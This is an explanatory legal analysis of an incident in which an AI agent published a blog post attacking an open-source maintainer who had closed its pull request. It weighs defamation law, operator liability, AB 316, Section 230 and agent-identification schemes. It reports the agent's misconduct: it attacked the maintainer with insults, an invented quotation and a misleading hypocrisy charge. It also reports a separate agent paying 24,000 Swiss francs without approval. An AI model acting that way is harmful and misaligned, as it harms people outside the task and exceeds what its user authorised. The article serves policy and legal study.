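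The plaintiff also has to show that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Shambaugh could easily show that the post reached other people and was about him, since it was on a public website with his name in the title. Injury would be harder to show, because he hasn't reported losing a job or any money. But courts presume harm from some kinds of statement, such as a false claim that someone is unfit for their profession. His lawyer could argue that statements damaging an engineer's reputation among programmers fall into this category.

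Shambaugh would probably count as a private person. Few people outside his field had heard of him before February, and the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that a defendant can't make someone a public figure by defaming them. The operator could reply that Shambaugh helps run widely used software and had publicly taken part in a debate about AI contributions.

### Fact and opinion in the February 11 post

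A statement can be defamatory only if a reader could take it as a claim of fact that someone could prove false. A statement that begins with "in my opinion" can still be defamatory because, as the Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), an opinion can imply false facts, including when the speaker gives reasons that are wrong or incomplete.

| Claim in the post | Fact or opinion? | Strength of a lawsuit over it |
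|---|---|---|
| He acted out of "insecurity, plain and simple". | Opinion about motives | Weak |
| He was protecting "his little fiefdom". | Insult | Very weak |
| He was prejudiced against AI. | Opinion, with a reason given | Weak |
| He decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". | Fact, and false | Weak, because many readers would not think worse of him |
| He wondered "what's my value?" | An invented thought | Moderate at best |
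| He was a hypocrite who blocked the kind of work he did himself. | Opinion that relies on incomplete facts | The strongest of these |

*When Words Become Legal Weapons* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) discusses whether calling someone a racist is an allegation of fact or an opinion. Courts have often treated it as opinion, especially when the speaker gives reasons. The agent's accusation of prejudice raises a similar question. The agent told readers that Shambaugh had closed the pull request because it came from an AI, so they could decide for themselves whether that was prejudice.

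The invented quotation looks worse, because in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) the Supreme Court let a man sue over quotations he said a journalist had made up. But the agent introduced its version of Shambaugh's thoughts with "Here's what I think actually happened", so most readers would probably recognise it as a guess.

The charge of hypocrisy is a more promising basis for a defamation claim because the agent told readers that Shambaugh did the same type of work, but not that he had found this improvement himself and left it for a beginner. A court could decide that this omission implied something false, or that "hypocrite" is a judgment that no evidence can prove or disprove.

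Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, which is fair in the everyday sense, but a judge might well disagree. A maintainer would have a much better case if an agent falsely accused them of taking a bribe to approve code.

### Can an operator be at fault for a post they never read?

The operator can't avoid liability just because software composed the text. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that a defendant can be liable for defamation for publishing words, or continuing to publish them, with the required state of mind, even without having written or spoken them. The operator had told the agent to create a blog and post to it often, so a court could reasonably treat the operator as the publisher.

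If the operator's account is true, they had not seen the post when it was published and couldn't have known it was false, so actual malice at that point would be very hard to prove. Negligence is more plausible, since the operator let the agent publish posts about other people without review. A newspaper that printed articles about named people without an editor reading them would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

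The operator could argue that nobody had confirmed an attack like this before, so they had no reason to expect one. In *Acting with AI*, which uses the incident as one of its four main examples, Yao (2026) considers the reply that people can foresee this general kind of failure, even if they can't predict the exact one. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide the blame between an operator and the developers.

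Yao therefore examines each stage of an agent's work to find when the agent left the task its user had authorised. In another example, a user wanted a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship while the user slept. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", a legal term for going off on one's own business. Employers usually have to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, but not for harm they cause on a frolic.

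The Davos agent clearly exceeded its authority, because nobody had approved a payment. It is less clear whether MJ Rathbun did, because replying to maintainers and blogging about them were part of its job, and the operator had told it to "respond how you want". An operator who gives that instruction has a poor argument that a hostile response was outside the job.

The operator may be more exposed to liability for what happened after publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator left the post up. The agent's apology then contradicted its main accusation. If the operator read both posts, they had good reason to doubt the attack and could have deleted it.

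In *Starbuck*, Adams noted that courts have accepted a refusal to retract a false statement as possible evidence of actual malice. Shambaugh would still have to prove what the operator read and when, and the operator deleted the server that might have held the evidence. The operator could also point out that Shambaugh had asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account.

### What California's AB 316 changes

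California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) took effect on January 1, 2026, six weeks before the attack. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes a description of the law as "a simple but powerful guardrail".

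If California law applied, the operator could not defeat a claim just by showing that the agent had acted alone. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on this defence "narrow but targeted". Shambaugh would still have to prove every element of defamation, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The operator could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, even though that argument is close to the banned one.

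Srinivasan (2026) objects that lawmakers wrote AB 316 for a simple chain of one developer, one deployer and one user, while businesses are already combining agents from several companies. MJ Rathbun was a single agent, but its operator switched between models, so Shambaugh can't blame a model's maker without knowing which model wrote the post. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that make each agent's part in an outcome traceable.

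### Model makers and OpenClaw's developers

US courts have begun to rule on AI-generated defamation, but the leading cases involve tools that gave false answers to users, not agents that used their own blogs to attack people.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked it to summarise a real lawsuit. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters had suffered no damage. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) says the court ruled on "relatively conventional grounds".

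The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if such warnings are enough, there is no point in bringing cases like this. The defence is less suited to agents, because people who read an agent's blog may not see a warning as ChatGPT's users do. MJ Rathbun's website did describe it as an AI agent, but some readers believed its post anyway.

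*Starbuck* has gone better for the plaintiff so far. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams said the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence, whereas Starbuck only had to describe a claim that could possibly succeed. Starbuck also says he had repeatedly warned Google about false statements before it produced the ones he is suing over. Adams has not decided whether Google defamed Starbuck.

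The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a case with more concrete damages. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

Shambaugh has neither advantage. He has not reported a financial loss, and there is no sign that anyone warned the model's maker about this agent before it published the attack. *Law Proofing the Future* offers another route, which is to hold a model's maker liable if a defective design led to the publication. Shambaugh could argue that a well-designed model would have refused to write the post, as he expected chatbots to do, but he would have to prove a defect in a model he can't identify.

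He could make a similar argument against OpenClaw's developers, because their software could run commands without anyone's approval. They could answer that it also had an approval feature and that the operator chose the agent's instructions. The Internet Governance Project wants researchers to spend more time on questions like this and less on whether machines are autonomous. It proposes renaming AI safety research "software liability research" and studying how to distribute the costs of faulty software. The group says the United States debated software liability 25 years ago and, to the extent that it reached a conclusion, decided there should be as little as possible.

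### GitHub's protection as host

GitHub hosted the post but is very unlikely to be liable for it. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied this protection even when a host knew about a defamatory post and left it up. GitHub's terms allow it to remove unlawful content, so a victim can ask it to take a post down, but the company can refuse.

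Model makers have a weaker claim to the same protection under Section 230, because their own systems generate the words. Google's three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck* did not include Section 230. A defendant who was sure of that defense would probably have raised it early, though its absence doesn't prove that the law can't help AI companies. MJ Rathbun's operator would also struggle to claim that "somebody else" provided the post, because the only other author was their own software.

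### A defendant without a name

Noam Kolt, a law professor who studies AI agents, argued in MIT Technology Review's article on the case that liability rules can't work while nobody can trace agents to their owners. A rule that makes operators pay for harm won't deter an operator who expects to stay anonymous. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) treats "visibility" alongside liability as something regulators and designers need to provide.

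The MJ Rathbun case supports Kolt's argument, although the agent's operator may be traceable. Shambaugh could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a court to order GitHub, the email provider and the company that rented out the server to disclose what they know. He wrote on The Shamblog that he had found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but kept them private because he didn't think "a witch hunt" would be productive.

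A court might refuse to order the operator identified, because US law protects anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted to know who had insulted him on a blog. The state's supreme court required him to show first that he had enough evidence for a defamation case. It then ruled against him because no reasonable reader would have taken the insults as fact. Not every state uses this test, but where it applies, the operator could stay anonymous because so much of the February 11 post is opinion.

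Shambaugh also has limited time to sue. The Wall Street Journal described him as a Denver engineer, and Colorado generally allows one year for libel claims. If Colorado law applies, the deadline is around February 11, 2027.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in the same MIT Technology Review article, compared running an agent to walking a dog. People generally accept a well-behaved dog off the leash if it comes when called, but expect an owner to keep a badly trained one under closer control. MJ Rathbun's operator fell short of this standard by letting an untested agent work on other people's projects and telling it not to come back with questions.

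The law on dog bites usefully extends Lazar's comparison. Some states hold owners liable only if they already knew the dog was dangerous, while others hold them liable from the first bite. Under the first rule, MJ Rathbun's operator could say that no one had heard of an agent attacking someone this way before. Later operators will find that harder to say because the case received so much publicity. But a victim can use either rule only if they know who owns the dog or, here, who operates the agent.

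### How agent identification would work

In his third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh called for policy on "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", and for platforms to have a duty to enforce the rules. He did not set out a detailed scheme there, but legal scholars and engineers have proposed several parts of one.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the basic requirement "thin" identity, which means tying every action by an AI to a human. They compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are, so that investigators can trace money laundering. A scheme for agents could work like this:

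1. The operator registers the agent with an issuer, such as a company or public agency, and proves who they are.
2. The issuer links the agent's ID to a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator's software keeps the private key secret, and anyone can look up the public one.
3. When the agent posts something, the software signs the request with the private key. The website checks the signature with the public key.
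4. The website labels the post as the work of a registered agent, without naming the owner.
5. If the agent harms someone, the issuer can forward a complaint, suspend the ID or, under a court order, identify the owner.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes an existing system called Web Bot Auth, in which a company's bot signs its requests with a key that only the company holds. Others can check the signature, but it identifies the company that provides the bot. For an OpenClaw agent running on someone's own machine, an issuer would also have to verify the individual owner's identity.

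With such a scheme, Shambaugh could have sent the operator a complaint on February 11, about six days before they came forward. He still would not have known whether the operator had ordered the attack, since a signature shows only whose agent sent the post. Yao proposes that developers also keep detailed logs of what an agent did and what its user told it. Those logs could show whether the operator ordered the attack, if the operator couldn't delete them.

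Arbel and colleagues think identifying the owner won't be enough as agents become more independent. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own but AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate. The AIs running it would have a reason to behave, because any agent's conduct that cost the A-corp money would leave them less to spend on their own goals. This would have made little difference to MJ Rathbun, which had nothing to lose.

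A draft bill in the US Senate includes a kind of register, but for another purpose. Senator Mark Warner released the draft, called the AI AGENT Act, on June 29, 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*). Companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission and certify that they meet duties on privacy, security and data use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In return, large platforms would have to give registered agents access. These duties mainly benefit an agent's user. Shambaugh needed protection from somebody else's agent, and a register of providers would not have told him who was running it.

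### Anonymity, privacy and evasion

Many people have good reasons not to give their names online. Some open-source contributors who go by a nickname live under governments that punish dissent. If the law required them to register before using an agent, they might have to choose between a useful tool and their safety. Keeping names sealed until a court orders disclosure would help, but a hacker could still steal the register and a hostile government could demand it.

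A permanent ID also creates a privacy problem for people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent uses the same ID to book a doctor's appointment, answer email and submit code, companies could combine these records into a detailed picture of its owner's life. An issuer could reduce the risk by giving the agent a different ID for each website and keeping the links between them secret. But this would make it harder for a website to recognise an agent that another site had banned, unless the issuer suspended all of the agent's IDs at once.

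Evasion is a more serious problem for the scheme. The newsletter AI Frontiers, which supports agent IDs, warns that malicious operators may cover their tracks and that some AIs could eventually run without any human owner. An operator who wants to harass somebody can leave the agent unregistered and have it post through an ordinary account. A website could stop this only by making every user prove they are human, which would intrude much further on privacy. Criminals could also pay other people to register agents for them, as money launderers do with bank accounts.

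But the scheme could still work on careless operators, who probably outnumber malicious ones. Someone like MJ Rathbun's operator might well register if GitHub required it to run a machine account. They might also supervise the agent more closely if they knew complaints would reach them by name.

GitHub could start identifying the people behind agents without a new law, because its terms already require a human owner for every machine account. It could ask that owner to verify their identity, which GitHub would keep private, and it could label everything the agent posts. Smaller hosts might not be able to afford the checks, and an operator could move an agent's blog to one of them. GitHub could still require the operator's ID before the agent opened a pull request or posted a link to the attack under it.
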